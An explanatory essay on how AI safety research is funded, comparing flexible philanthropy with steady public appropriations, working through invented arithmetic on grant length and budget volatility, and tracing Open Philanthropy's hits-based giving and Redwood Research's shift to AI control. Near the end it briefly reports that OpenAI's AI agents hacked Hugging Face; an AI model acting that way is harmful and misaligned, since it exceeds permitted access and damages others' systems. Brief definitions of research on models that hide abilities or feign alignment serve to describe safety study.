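# Stable or Flexible Funding for AI Safety Research

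## The two funding structures and the case made for each

AI safety research looks for ways to prevent harm from AI, above all from systems more capable than today's. The companies that build AI do and fund some of this research themselves. Researchers in universities and non-profit institutes rely mostly on philanthropists, who can give, move or withdraw money within months, and on governments, whose legislatures approve budgets in advance. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a January 2025 survey of grant databases, cites an estimate of about $9 million in funding for the whole field in 2017. By 2026 a single philanthropic funder was on course to commit over $1 billion in one year, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Funders and researchers disagree about whether the research benefits more from money that funders can redirect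 quickly or from money that arrives on a known schedule for years.

The money pays for several research agendas, meaning lines of work with their own questions and methods. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a 2025 call for technical projects from the organisation that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, listed 21 areas. Most of them belong to one of these agendas:

- Model evaluations measure what an AI system can do and how it behaves, including whether it could do something dangerous or hide that ability from its testers.
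- Adversarial testing searches for inputs that make a model break rules its developers tried to enforce.
- AI control designs monitoring and restrictions that should hold even if a model has goals its developers never intended.
- Interpretability examines the internal workings of a neural network to find out how it produces its outputs.
- Research on misaligned behaviour provokes failures in the laboratory, such as a model that pretends to share its trainers' aims, in order to study them.
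- Scalable oversight looks for ways to check work that people cannot judge unaided, for instance by having AI systems debate each other.
- Alignment theory seeks principles that would predict how a trained system will act in new situations, including a system far beyond human ability.

Formal verification, which was not among the 21 areas, seeks mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification.

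### From a donor to a research team

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder in the field. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, but its staff choose most of the grants. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual steps. An employee, the grant investigator, finds a promising researcher or organisation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator spends one to three months examining the proposed grant, and the prospective grantee spends about 20 hours answering questions. Complex and multi-year grants take four to six months. Senior staff then decide, often within two weeks, and a separate legal body such as the Good Ventures Foundation runs its own checks and pays the grantee. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for American non-profits, 50 for American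 universities and 76 for universities abroad. Fewer than one in 200 grants fell through after the staff had approved them.

The process has since become faster. In 2026 a typical grant needed active agreement from only one person besides the investigator, and Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Smaller funders can move as quickly with fewer staff. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, describes Manifund, an open platform where a grant can take days. Manifund distributes part of its money through regranting, in which individuals receive a budget and make grants on their own judgement.

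Ending support for an agenda takes a funder even less effort than starting it. Grants have end dates, and Coefficient Giving investigates again before renewing one, so a funder that has lost interest in an agenda can let its grants run out. Donors can also leave the funders. Lightcone Commons, a platform that pools donors and grant evaluators, lets its funders join or quit at any time and requires no advance commitment.

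### From a legislature to a research team

Public research funding starts with the government's annual budget. NSF's *Federal Budgeting and Appropriations Process* sets out the calendar for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports research across most of the sciences. In July, the White House budget office starts telling agencies how much to ask for and what to prioritise. The president sends a request to Congress the following February. Twelve subcommittees in each chamber hold hearings, the House and the Senate write their own bills, and the two chambers negotiate a single version for the president to sign. The result is an appropriation, money that the legislature votes for a public body, usually for one year. The fiscal year starts on 1 October, 15 months after the first guidance.

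If Congress misses that date, it needs a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running mostly at the previous year's level. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline* describes passing a first resolution at the end of September as common practice. If Congress doesn't pass a stopgap either, agencies close. A 43-day shutdown in late 2025 left NSF with cancelled review panels and a backlog of unread proposals.

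Once it has the money, the agency publishes a call for proposals, or solicitation. Under NSF's procedure, applicants have at least 90 days to write a proposal. A programme officer then sends it to outside experts, who review it individually or as a panel and judge its intellectual merit and likely benefit to society. The officer weighs their advice against the balance of the whole portfolio, including the case for high-risk work, and recommends an award to a division director. NSF tries to reach that point within six months, and a grants office generally needs another 30 days to issue the award to a university. An idea that required new money from Congress could therefore take about two years to reach a research team. Existing programmes are quicker, and NSF also has small schemes for urgent or exploratory work, in which its own staff review proposals without outside experts.

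NSF loosened these rules when it was short of staff after the shutdown. Its memo to employees, *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), cut the minimum number of reviews from three to two and let officers recommend an award without a panel discussion. Public funders can change their procedures quickly, though in this case a crisis forced the change.

### The case for flexible philanthropy

Elected officials have to show results before the next election, and voters tend to punish spending that produces nothing. Companies have to satisfy investors. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, argues in *Just Giving* (2018) and in an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review that a private foundation escapes both pressures, since nobody can vote it out or stop buying its products. He regards this lack of accountability as a serious problem for a democracy. But in what he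 calls the discovery argument, it is also the one feature that could justify foundations, because it leaves them free to pay for experiments that may fail or take decades to succeed.

Reich also argues that a foundation should find out what works and offer the result to the public, which may take it over, rather than run a successful experiment forever, because even the largest foundation is tiny beside the state or the market. People who cite his argument for its praise of risk can easily miss this step. His example is Andrew Carnegie, who helped build more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917 on condition that towns contributed too, usually 10 per cent a year. Carnegie's programme ended soon afterwards, and the towns kept the libraries.

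AI safety fits the pattern reasonably well in its early years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) recounts that Open Philanthropy began making grants for research on AI risk in 2015, and that Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, the same year. Public money came later, when NSF announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* makes a rough guess that academic research independent of the field's main donors amounted to about $1 million a year before this programme.

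Supporters of flexible funding also argue that it can respond faster. AI systems can change a great deal before money approved by Congress reaches a laboratory, and a question that mattered at the time of the vote may matter less when the researcher starts work. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for a pooled fund, promises donors that its staff will follow the field in real time and act within days. A flexible funder can also practise hits-based giving, which accepts many failures in exchange for a few large successes, and can end failed projects without asking a legislature. On this view, being able to decide later, when more is known, is valuable in itself.

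It is less clear how much of Reich's reasoning applies to AI safety. He writes about experiments in social policy, such as preschools and school finance, and he names basic research at universities as an uncertain venture that governments can fund perfectly well. The long view he hopes for also depends on endowments that outlast their founders, whereas much of the money in AI safety comes from living donors who can change their minds. Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines*, a reply to Reich, points out that wanting to take risks may be a reason to prefer foundations that spend everything and close. That would suit a donor who expects the decisive years for AI to come soon, but it gives up the long view.

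Reich himself doubts that foundations are bold in practice, and quotes observers who find them cautious and late. AI safety funding shows signs of the same caution. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy set a high bar for "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence" and for conceptual work on future risks, and admitted a bias towards areas its evaluators already knew. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Braun (2026) complained that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". This evidence is limited, since Braun's is a single complaint and Open Philanthropy did not rule out funding such work, but funders who are free to take risks will not necessarily take them.

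### The case for steady appropriations

People who prefer public budgets argue first that good research teams form slowly. A laboratory has to recruit people, train them on its own methods and code, and keep them long enough to use what they have learnt. A doctorate in Britain typically takes four years, whereas the single-project grants in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call typically ran for six months to two years. In 2022 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, announced £117 million for doctoral training centres in AI, enough to support at least 500 students for four years each. AI safety is only part of what these centres may study, but a student who starts there knows who will pay for the final year, and a supervisor can set a problem that takes the full four years.

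Equipment and pay strengthen the case for stable funding. Experiments on large models need expensive computing, and a laboratory that buys its own machines needs staff to run them for as long as they last. But some employees of EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory with a budget under $3 million, have tripled or quadrupled their pay by leaving for AI companies, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. A government will not match those salaries either, but it can offer a post that will still exist in five years, which may matter a good deal to someone with a family or a mortgage.

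Government funding also offers accountability. A citizen who dislikes how NSF spends money can vote against the legislators who fund it, and an applicant whom NSF turns down receives the reviews and an explanation, and can ask for reconsideration. Citizens and applicants have no comparable rights against a private donor. The National Science Board (2026), which oversees NSF, studied the agency's methods and concluded that competition with expert review is the best way to award funds. The board was judging its own institution, so the finding deserves some caution. Expert review also depends on finding available experts. FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies, reports that NSF struggles to recruit reviewers for small research communities and fast-moving technologies. AI safety has both problems, since it is a small field that studies a fast-moving technology.

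Scale is the argument for government funding that has held up least well. NSF spends about $8 billion a year, roughly $1 billion of it on computer science, and UKRI's budget is about £8 billion, so either could far outspend a private donor if it chose to. Neither has spent anything close to that on AI safety. NSF's dedicated programme came to $10 million a year, while Coefficient Giving's commitments to the field in 2026 are comparable to NSF's entire computer science budget. The argument still holds for how much governments could spend and how long they could sustain that spending.

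### Volatility, flexibility and security

In both arguments, "philanthropic" means nearly the same as "flexible", and "public" nearly the same as "steady". This confuses who pays with how much the total varies and who is free to change direction. Volatility means large year-to-year changes in the total money available, whether or not anyone chose them. Flexibility is the freedom to move money or effort to a different research question, and a funder may have it while its grantees do not, or the reverse. Security is a team's assurance of funding for a known number of years.

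A funder's total spending can vary from year to year even when the teams it supports have secure funding. Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on AI safety used to fluctuate, partly because it recorded multi-year grants in the year it made them. Its 2021 grant of $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley looks like a spike on a chart of annual totals, but it gave the centre five years of support. Other fluctuations come with no such security. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that some of the field's main donors hold so much of their wealth in AI that a crash in the industry would shrink their giving.

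Conversely, an agency's budget may barely move while the researchers it funds depend on repeated applications. NSF applicants submit an average of 2.3 proposals for every award they win. Funding security also depends on the type of award. NSF tells its officers to prefer standard grants, which commit the whole sum at the start, over continuing grants, whose yearly instalments depend on later budgets. A team with a standard grant is less exposed to later decisions by Congress, but committing several years of money at once leaves less for new awards to other applicants that year.

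The table sorts teams by how secure their funding is and how free they are to change their agenda. Funding counts as secure if it is assured for roughly three years or more.

| | Free to change its agenda | Bound to an agreed agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Epoch AI, a research institute with $68 million over three years from Coefficient Giving | A UKRI doctoral training centre in AI, with four-year studentships in a set priority area |
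| Insecure | An independent researcher on a small grant from the Long-Term Future Fund | A team on a single-project grant from Open Philanthropy, typically for six months to two years |

Philanthropists pay for three of the four examples. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, is using part of its new money to add work on the economics of AI, so a long grant has not tied it to its old questions. The Long-Term Future Fund's median AI safety grant was about $25,000, enough for one person to pursue an idea for some months. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warns that the fund is in a transitional period, so its payments may now come late. Public funding doesn't have to tie recipients to a fixed plan either. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) employs programme directors who can redirect or stop projects without a review panel, though only the directors have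 that freedom, and it leaves the teams less secure.

The conflict is therefore between a funder's flexibility and a team's security. Coefficient Giving, for example, cannot promise Epoch AI three years of funding and also keep the right to redirect the money partway through. A team can have both secure funding and the freedom to change its agenda, but only if the funder gives up some control over the research.

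## How to tell when the freedom to switch is worth its cost

A funder that pays for one year at a time can see how AI develops before choosing what to support next. Economists call the worth of that freedom option value. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) builds a theory of company investment around it. A company that builds a factory cannot easily turn it back into money, and it gives up the chance to wait, learn more about demand and perhaps not build. The factory's expected earnings therefore have to cover the value of that lost chance as well as the cost of building. In an earlier paper, Pindyck calculated that under moderate uncertainty a company should build much less capacity than it would if it could undo the investment.

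A promise of several years' funding is hard to undo, which is an argument for short grants. But short grants bring adjustment costs, which are the losses to funders and teams from hiring, training, closing and restarting when a budget or agenda changes. Short grants are better only if the freedom to switch is worth more than these costs plus the daily harm from insecure funding. Simple arithmetic shows which quantities a funder would need to estimate.

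### Two years of grants, with invented numbers

Suppose a funder has 10 units of money to spend in each of two years, and research agenda A produces 1 unit of useful research per unit of money. With probability p, changes in AI after the first year make A mostly obsolete, reducing its output to 0.2 units per unit of money. All figures in this example are invented.

If the funder promises both years of funding to a team bound to agenda A, it gets 10 units of research in the first year. In the second year it gets 10 if AI has not changed and 2 if it has. The expected total is 20 − 8p.

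Yearly grants let the funder drop A after a change and hire a new team for a better agenda. The new team produces 0.6 per unit of money in its first year, because it is still recruiting and learning. Yearly grants also reduce output when nothing changes, because researchers spend time reapplying and looking for safer jobs. If this insecurity reduces output by 15 per cent, the funder gets 8.5 units in a normal year and 5.1 in a new team's first year. The expected total is 17 − 3.4p, which beats the fixed commitment only if p is above about 0.65. If insecurity reduces output by only 5 per cent, the total is 19 − 3.8p and yearly grants are better once p is above about 0.24. Two funders who agree about the future of AI could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how much insecurity reduces output.

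The funder could also guarantee both years and let the team choose its own agenda. Suppose the team switches after a change and works at half its normal productivity in the second year. Expected total output is then 20 − 5p. This is higher than under the fixed commitment whenever p is above zero, because the team produces 5 units instead of 2 after a change and the same amount if there is none. It is higher than under yearly grants at every p if insecurity lowers output by 15 per cent, and for p below about 0.83 if insecurity lowers output by 5 per cent.

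| Arrangement | Expected output | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed commitment to A | 20 − 8p | 19.2 | 16.0 | 12.8 |
| Yearly grants, 15% loss | 17 − 3.4p | 16.7 | 15.3 | 13.9 |
| Yearly grants, 5% loss | 19 − 3.8p | 18.6 | 17.1 | 15.6 |
| Secure team, free to switch | 20 − 5p | 19.5 | 17.5 | 15.5 |

### How badly an old agenda ages

Yearly grants do well in the example partly because agenda A suddenly loses 80 per cent of its productivity. If it lost only 40 per cent, yearly grants would not beat the fixed commitment at any p, even with the smaller loss from insecurity. The power to replace a team is worth its drawbacks only if the funder expects drastic changes, not just frequent ones.

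Estimates of how fast safety research goes out of date vary widely. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argued that people see distant threats poorly. Research on a specific problem done decades early could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because it may address the wrong risk or duplicate what others would have done anyway. Ord was writing when a survey of experts gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so his discount applies to a much longer wait than most funders now have in mind. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, guessed that the existing stock of safety research loses about 3 per cent of its value each year, with a range of 1 to 20 per cent. Even the top of that range is much milder than the invented shock, although it applies to the value of finished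 research, not the productivity of new work.

The length of the commitment also matters, because a long commitment to a fixed agenda is much riskier than a short one. If the example is extended to a third year, the new team reaches full productivity in that year and agenda A is still obsolete. With a 15 per cent loss from insecurity, yearly grants then beat the fixed commitment once p is above about 0.36, down from 0.65. With a 5 per cent loss, the threshold is 0.12.

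In the third year, a team that may change its own agenda outperforms one on yearly grants at every p if it has recovered, whichever loss from insecurity applies. If it is still at half productivity, the team on yearly grants does better once p is above about 0.24, assuming a 5 per cent loss from insecurity.

### How well researchers change subject

Most studies of scientists who change subject find disadvantages to switching. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares the same researchers at different times and finds that a one-standard-deviation rise in specialisation is associated with about 25 per cent more citations per paper, though this benefit shrinks over a career. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how much targeted funding it takes to get scientists to change topic,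 and found that even a small change required a substantial amount. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued these grants, which may more than offset the extra cost.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who change discipline face a penalty as early as doctoral admissions, before they have much reputation or expertise to lose. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, so contacts may explain part of it.

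*Become a better you* (Yu, 2021) found the opposite pattern among more than 14,000 authors in physics. Larger changes of direction went with rising impact and no change in the number of papers. The physicists who moved may have been the ones with a good idea to move to, so this is not evidence that anyone would benefit from switching. Evidence for a penalty has similar weaknesses. One study found that impact fell as scientists moved further from their past work. An anonymous review of it, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), objected that the study neglected the benefits of moving and that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result.

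These findings make it plausible that productivity temporarily halves, but they do not establish it. Citations are also an imperfect measure, since a paper can be widely cited without making AI safer. Still, the contrast between Myers and Yu suggests that teams may do better when they choose to switch than when a funder has to pay them to, which would favour secure funding with the freedom to switch.

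A secure team may decline to switch because it is too attached to agenda A to notice that A is obsolete, and the arrangement then works like the fixed commitment. In the two-year example with a 15 per cent loss from insecurity, the secure team still does better than a team on yearly grants if it switches in a little over half the cases where it should, even when a change is certain. With a 5 per cent loss and an even chance of change, it has to switch in nearly three-quarters of those cases.

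Keeping researchers on secure pay can preserve the option to start a project later. In *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms*, Choo (2026) points out that a company may keep a researcher while it waits for equipment or a technical breakthrough, so that it can act quickly when the project becomes possible. That decision can't be judged by whether the project succeeds, because sensible preparation can fail. Choo would ask whether an actual research programme exists and whether the company considered other feasible uses of the researcher's time. A funder could ask the same questions about a team with several years of guaranteed funding.

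### What insecurity costs

The loss from insecurity affects the result as much as the chance of change does, and it is easier to study. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, presented American professors with hypothetical grants. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 of a grant for one more year to spend it, at institutions where the median grant was $300,000 over three years. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Realistic changes in a grant's length or size shifted the probability of choosing a given strategy by just one or two percentage points.

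For tenured professors, then, the loss may be closer to 5 per cent than 15. The survey is weaker evidence about staff at a small non-profit, who may lose their jobs when a grant ends. For them, the measured losses from funding gaps in biomedical laboratories are a better guide. Myers and Tham also asked about having more time to spend a given sum, which is different from receiving income for more years.

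Insecure funding can also stop people from committing to a project. In *Providing Certainty*, Choi, Schlom and Zhu (2026) model a funder that wants a recipient to make an irreversible investment early, when the recipient would rather wait for news about future support. In their opening example, which has two periods, investing costs the recipient 6 and brings it 1 in each period from then on, plus whatever support the funder provides at the end. Each unit of support will cost the funder either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and nobody learns which until the second period.

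If the funder could reserve its support for recipients who invested early, its cheapest plan would be to provide 8 when support is cheap and nothing when it is expensive. If it cannot, this plan fails because the recipient does better by waiting and investing only if support turns out to be cheap. The funder must then promise 5 when support is cheap and 3 when it is expensive. Average support is still 4, but the funder's expected cost rises from 4 to 5.5.

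Promising stable funding makes a funder less flexible, so it should do this only when it has no simpler way to get grantees to invest early. It can see whether a laboratory has hired engineers and make a grant depend on that. It is harder to see whether a student has really committed to AI safety or is keeping a job in industry open, so a credible promise of support may be worth the lost flexibility in that case.

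### When uneven budgets help

Volatility is a separate problem from the choice of agenda. The second million usually buys less research than the first, since funders try to pay for the best projects first. A simple model sets output equal to the square root of spending, so four times the money buys twice the research. Budgets of 10 and 10 then produce 6.32 units over two years, while budgets of 5 and 15 produce 6.11, which is 3.4 per cent less. With a wider swing, to budgets of 2 and 18, output is 10.6 per cent lower than with equal budgets.

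The square root is spending raised to the power 0.5. Cook and Corlouer used a power of 0.3 in their model, with a range from 0.1 to 0.6. Cook made these estimates and says he spent as little as five minutes on some of them. With a power of 0.3, budgets of 5 and 15 lose 2.9 per cent. No power in the range makes the loss much larger than 3.4 per cent, so the exact curve matters little for a swing of this size.

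The timing of the money matters much more. Suppose a unit of research is worth 0.6 in one year and 1.4 in the other, perhaps because a new kind of model has just made an important experiment possible. With the square root again, uneven money produces 6.9 per cent more value than steady money if the larger budget comes in the better year, and 13.8 per cent less if it comes in the worse one. If the timing is random, the average is the same 3.4 per cent loss as before. The larger budget has to come in the better year about two times in three for uneven money to match steady money, and nearly three times in four if the power is 0.3. Donors whose wealth is in AI companies have no guarantee that their larger budgets will come in the better years.

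Good timing may not be enough if the extra money has to go to new teams. Suppose the budget rises from 5 to 15 in the better year, and the additional 10 units go to teams working at 0.6 of normal productivity, as in the grants example. The 15 units then buy as much work as 11 would from experienced teams, and the 6.9 per cent gain becomes a 5.4 per cent loss. The new teams would have to reach about 77 per cent of normal productivity to break even.

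### How saving changes the result

A funder that can save doesn't have to spend its money in the year it arrives. If both years are equally good and the budget of 15 comes first, the funder can keep 5 for the second year and avoid the loss entirely. If one year is better, the ideal split of the 20 units is about 3.1 in the worse year and 16.9 in the better, which beats equal spending by 7.7 per cent. But saving only moves money later, so a funder that cannot borrow still can't take advantage of a good year that comes before the money. The table compares each case with spending 10 units every year and leaves out investment returns and the cost of building new teams.

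| Larger budget | Better year | Without saving | With saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | First year | +6.9% | +6.9% |
| First year | Second year | −13.8% | +7.7% |
| Second year | First year | −13.8% | −13.8% |
| Second year | Second year | +6.9% | +7.7% |

A funder with a steady 10 units a year could also gain the 7.7 per cent by saving for a better second year, so the benefit doesn't depend on volatile income. The funder would have to know in advance that the second year will be better, and be allowed to carry money over. A public agency can't carry money over if its appropriation expires at the end of the year.

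AI safety donors disagree about how much flexibility to keep. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from the research organisation Forethought, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for holding most philanthropic money until AI systems are rapidly speeding up AI progress. They think investments could plausibly grow 10-fold to 100-fold by then. They also expect AI that can replace human labour to remove the hiring bottleneck, which would greatly reduce adjustment costs.

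In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) argues that a large donor should spend 30 to 50 per cent of its money before the end of 2029, not the 5 per cent or so that a draft by MacAskill suggested. One reason is that other donors own AI shares too, so a fortune that grows tenfold may be no larger a share of the total funding available. Another is that new organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust. *we need unhobbled donors*, a post on LessWrong, similarly argues that credibility with policymakers and AI companies can take years to build, and that little can substitute for it later.

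MacAskill shares some of this worry. He suspects his argument might fail if giving away large sums well depends on learning from experience in sequential steps that AI labour can't speed up. He also agrees that spending now on whatever will help donors give more effectively later often looks like the best option. Carol N thinks most ordinary grants already do this, because they start organisations and give funders practice. A donor who accepts this would save much less than the square-root example implies.

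## Hits-based giving at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving chooses its grants through hits-based giving, an approach it announced in 2016 as Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who then approved its grants with Cari Tuna, wrote on Open Philanthropy's website that it would even support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail. It made risks from advanced AI a high priority the same year, according to Open Philanthropy's list of its main lessons. Much of AI safety research has therefore developed with money from a funder that expected many of its projects to fail.

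### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky starts from expected value, the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. He compares two imaginary grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder who wants to maximise expected value should find them equally attractive.

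That is a reason to accept risk, but not to look for it. Karnofsky's reason to look for it is that one very large success could make up for many failures, and he gives examples from history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields in poor countries, and many people credit the Green Revolution that followed with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, a wealthy feminist, was by one account the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States spent heavily on changing the legal profession, though they couldn't predict whether they would succeed. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good.

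He adds that philanthropists don't have to make a profit or justify their work to a wide audience, the same advantage Reich sees in foundations. Venture capitalists already rely on hits, and the returns from a few very successful companies can cover all their failed investments.

Karnofsky's examples may reflect survivorship bias, because people remember the gambles that paid off. He concedes the point in a footnote but replies that he did not search a huge pool for his examples, since each donor would have been on a short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in that issue. This only partly answers the objection, because there are many issues and historians mostly write about the ones where something happened.

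Karnofsky tests rules for funders by asking whether they would have blocked the greatest successes, and he rejects several that sound sensible on this basis. Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence or expert agreement, since an idea with both has probably found funders already. It also would not avoid controversy or expect to justify every grant convincingly in writing.

He also declined to put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. Many of his staff belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and reason, and he shared a house with friends who had similar interests. He argued that if he barred friends from advising him or applying for money, he would lose some of the people whose opinions he valued most. Instead, staff would tell decision-makers about their connections, look for the best counter-arguments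 and consult colleagues without such ties.

Instead of these rules, Karnofsky relies on the judgement of a few well-informed people. They should choose problems that are important, neglected and tractable, and consider the best and worst plausible results of each grant. As few people as possible should decide, because a compromise among many is likely to be defensible but not extraordinary. When they find a strong leader, they should attach few or no conditions to the money, which gives much of the funder's flexibility to the team.

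### A more cautious version

*Hits-Based Giving*, the statement now on Coefficient Giving's website, keeps the two imaginary grants and most of the reasoning, but the funder now expects fewer failures. Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy would fail, whereas Coefficient Giving expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. It also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to prefer safer projects, even when a riskier one looks better in theory.

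Coefficient Giving still doesn't insist on strong evidence. But its staff don't fund a project if they aren't sure what success would look like, and they look for people with excellent records. These conditions probably prevent some waste, but they also make funding harder to get for the kind of person Karnofsky described as ideal in 2016, someone with an unusual approach that few others appreciate.

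Coefficient Giving names three examples of its own hits: its support from 2017 for David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on protein design; its early funding of campaigns to allow more housing; and its grants to groups that persuaded over 2,700 companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. It also admits disappointments, such as advocacy for pandemic preparedness that won little of the public money it sought. None of the three hits is in AI safety, but that isn't evidence that the AI grants failed, because success there might mean preventing a disaster, which nobody could observe.

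Risky projects are only part of what Coefficient Giving funds. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion between 2026 and 2028 to programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends, mostly based on careful evidence about global health. A private donor can evidently commit money years ahead when it wants to.

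### The first AI safety grants

Open Philanthropy's early AI grants ranged from fairly safe to very speculative. In August 2016 it gave the University of California, Berkeley, about $5.6 million over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. That year it also gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on mathematical theories of AI, despite strong reservations about its research. A year later, after one respected outside researcher had reviewed some of MIRI's work very favourably, Open Philanthropy gave the institute $3.75 million over three years.

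The MIRI grants followed Karnofsky's advice to side with particular experts when experts disagree. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt recall that by 2021 MIRI had more or less given up on its main technical project, which Shlegeris had worked on. By Karnofsky's reasoning, a funder should expect such outcomes often.

The most contested grant went to OpenAI, then a non-profit. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Other backers had pledged $1 billion, so OpenAI hardly depended on the grant. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it some influence over how a leading AI laboratory treated safety. It disclosed at the time that two OpenAI researchers were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky.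 Five months later, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it worked with, so outsiders can no longer judge how well it handles them.

OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019 and released ChatGPT in 2022, a year after Karnofsky left the board. Critics argue that Open Philanthropy gave money and credibility to a company that went on to speed up the development of AI. Open Philanthropy's defenders can reply that OpenAI would have had plenty of money anyway, and that a board seat was worth the grant. Nobody can know what OpenAI would have done without the grant, so the dispute is unlikely to end.

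Later grants to universities and non-profits were often modest. Open Philanthropy's grants list includes $1.5 million for alignment research at Stanford in 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* records $1.25 million over two years for a small non-profit that studied how to align AI with human interests.

### Redwood Research changes its agenda

Redwood Research, the non-profit that Shlegeris leads, began working on AI safety in mid-2021 with about six people. Open Philanthropy soon recommended four grants to it totaling $9.42 million. In 2022 Open Philanthropy added $10.7 million over 18 months, and later another $5.3 million. All of this was general support, which Redwood could spend on any research it chose.

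Redwood started with adversarial testing, added interpretability and planned to double its technical staff every six months. According to Shlegeris, the first project went surprisingly badly. In December 2022, he and Greenblatt began to seriously doubt that their kind of interpretability would deliver what they had hoped. They spent the first half of 2023 on related problems and had settled on AI control by late 2023. Two or three people finished the first paper on it in about four months.

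The table lists Redwood's grants alongside its research and staff. Most of the dates come from Longterm Wiki's *General Support*, a database entry on Redwood's grants. The $36 million figure comes from Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

| Date | Grant | Redwood at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $9.4 million | Adversarial testing, with interpretability about to begin; staff growing from 6 to about 12 |
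| August 2022 | $10.7 million | Both agendas; about 20 people, including interns |
| June 2023 | $5.3 million | Doubts about interpretability; staff leaving |
| Late 2023 | None listed | AI control; 4 full-time staff |
| May 2025 | $1.1 million | AI control and misaligned behaviour; about 12 full-time staff during 2025 |
| November 2025 | $36 million | The same agendas, with plans to grow |
| 2026 | Over $70 million for two years | Rapid expansion |

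The first large grant after the change of agenda therefore came about two years later. Longterm Wiki lists no grants between June 2023 and May 2025, but it also omits the $36 million, so it may be missing others. Redwood shrank to two people after the control paper and was not keen to hire, so it had little use for a large grant, and the delay doesn't prove that the funder was slow.

In 2023 it mattered more that Redwood could spend its existing money on a new question without asking anyone. The August 2022 grant covered both the months of doubt and the first work on control. Open Philanthropy did not have to spot a promising new agenda and move money to it, because the researchers switched to it themselves. Redwood was close to being a secure team that is free to switch, the arrangement that did well in the previous section's arithmetic.

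A long grant with no conditions protects an organisation's freedom but doesn't oblige it to keep any of its staff. Redwood's employees had much less security than Redwood did. When they asked how secure their jobs were, Greenblatt recalls, the honest answer was "Not at all." Some left because their project was going badly, and others because they or their managers had lost enthusiasm for working together. The leaders also considered closing the organisation and joining AI companies to put control into practice there.

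By 2026 the early grants looked much better than they had in early 2023, when a reviewer could reasonably have called them a failure. When AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, OpenAI chose Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the incident. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that the early AI bets had "aged really well". Redwood's success is good evidence for this, though it came from an agenda that did not exist when Open Philanthropy made its first grants.

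### Bigger grants and faster decisions

In 2025, Open Philanthropy invited any technical researcher to propose technical projects. Its announcement, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, noted that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. Longterm Wiki puts the planned budget at roughly $40 million, with substantially more available if the proposals were good enough. An open call with a long list of areas resembles a government programme more than Karnofsky's ideal, in which a trusted specialist finds an unusual person and backs them, but it reaches researchers whom no specialist has met.

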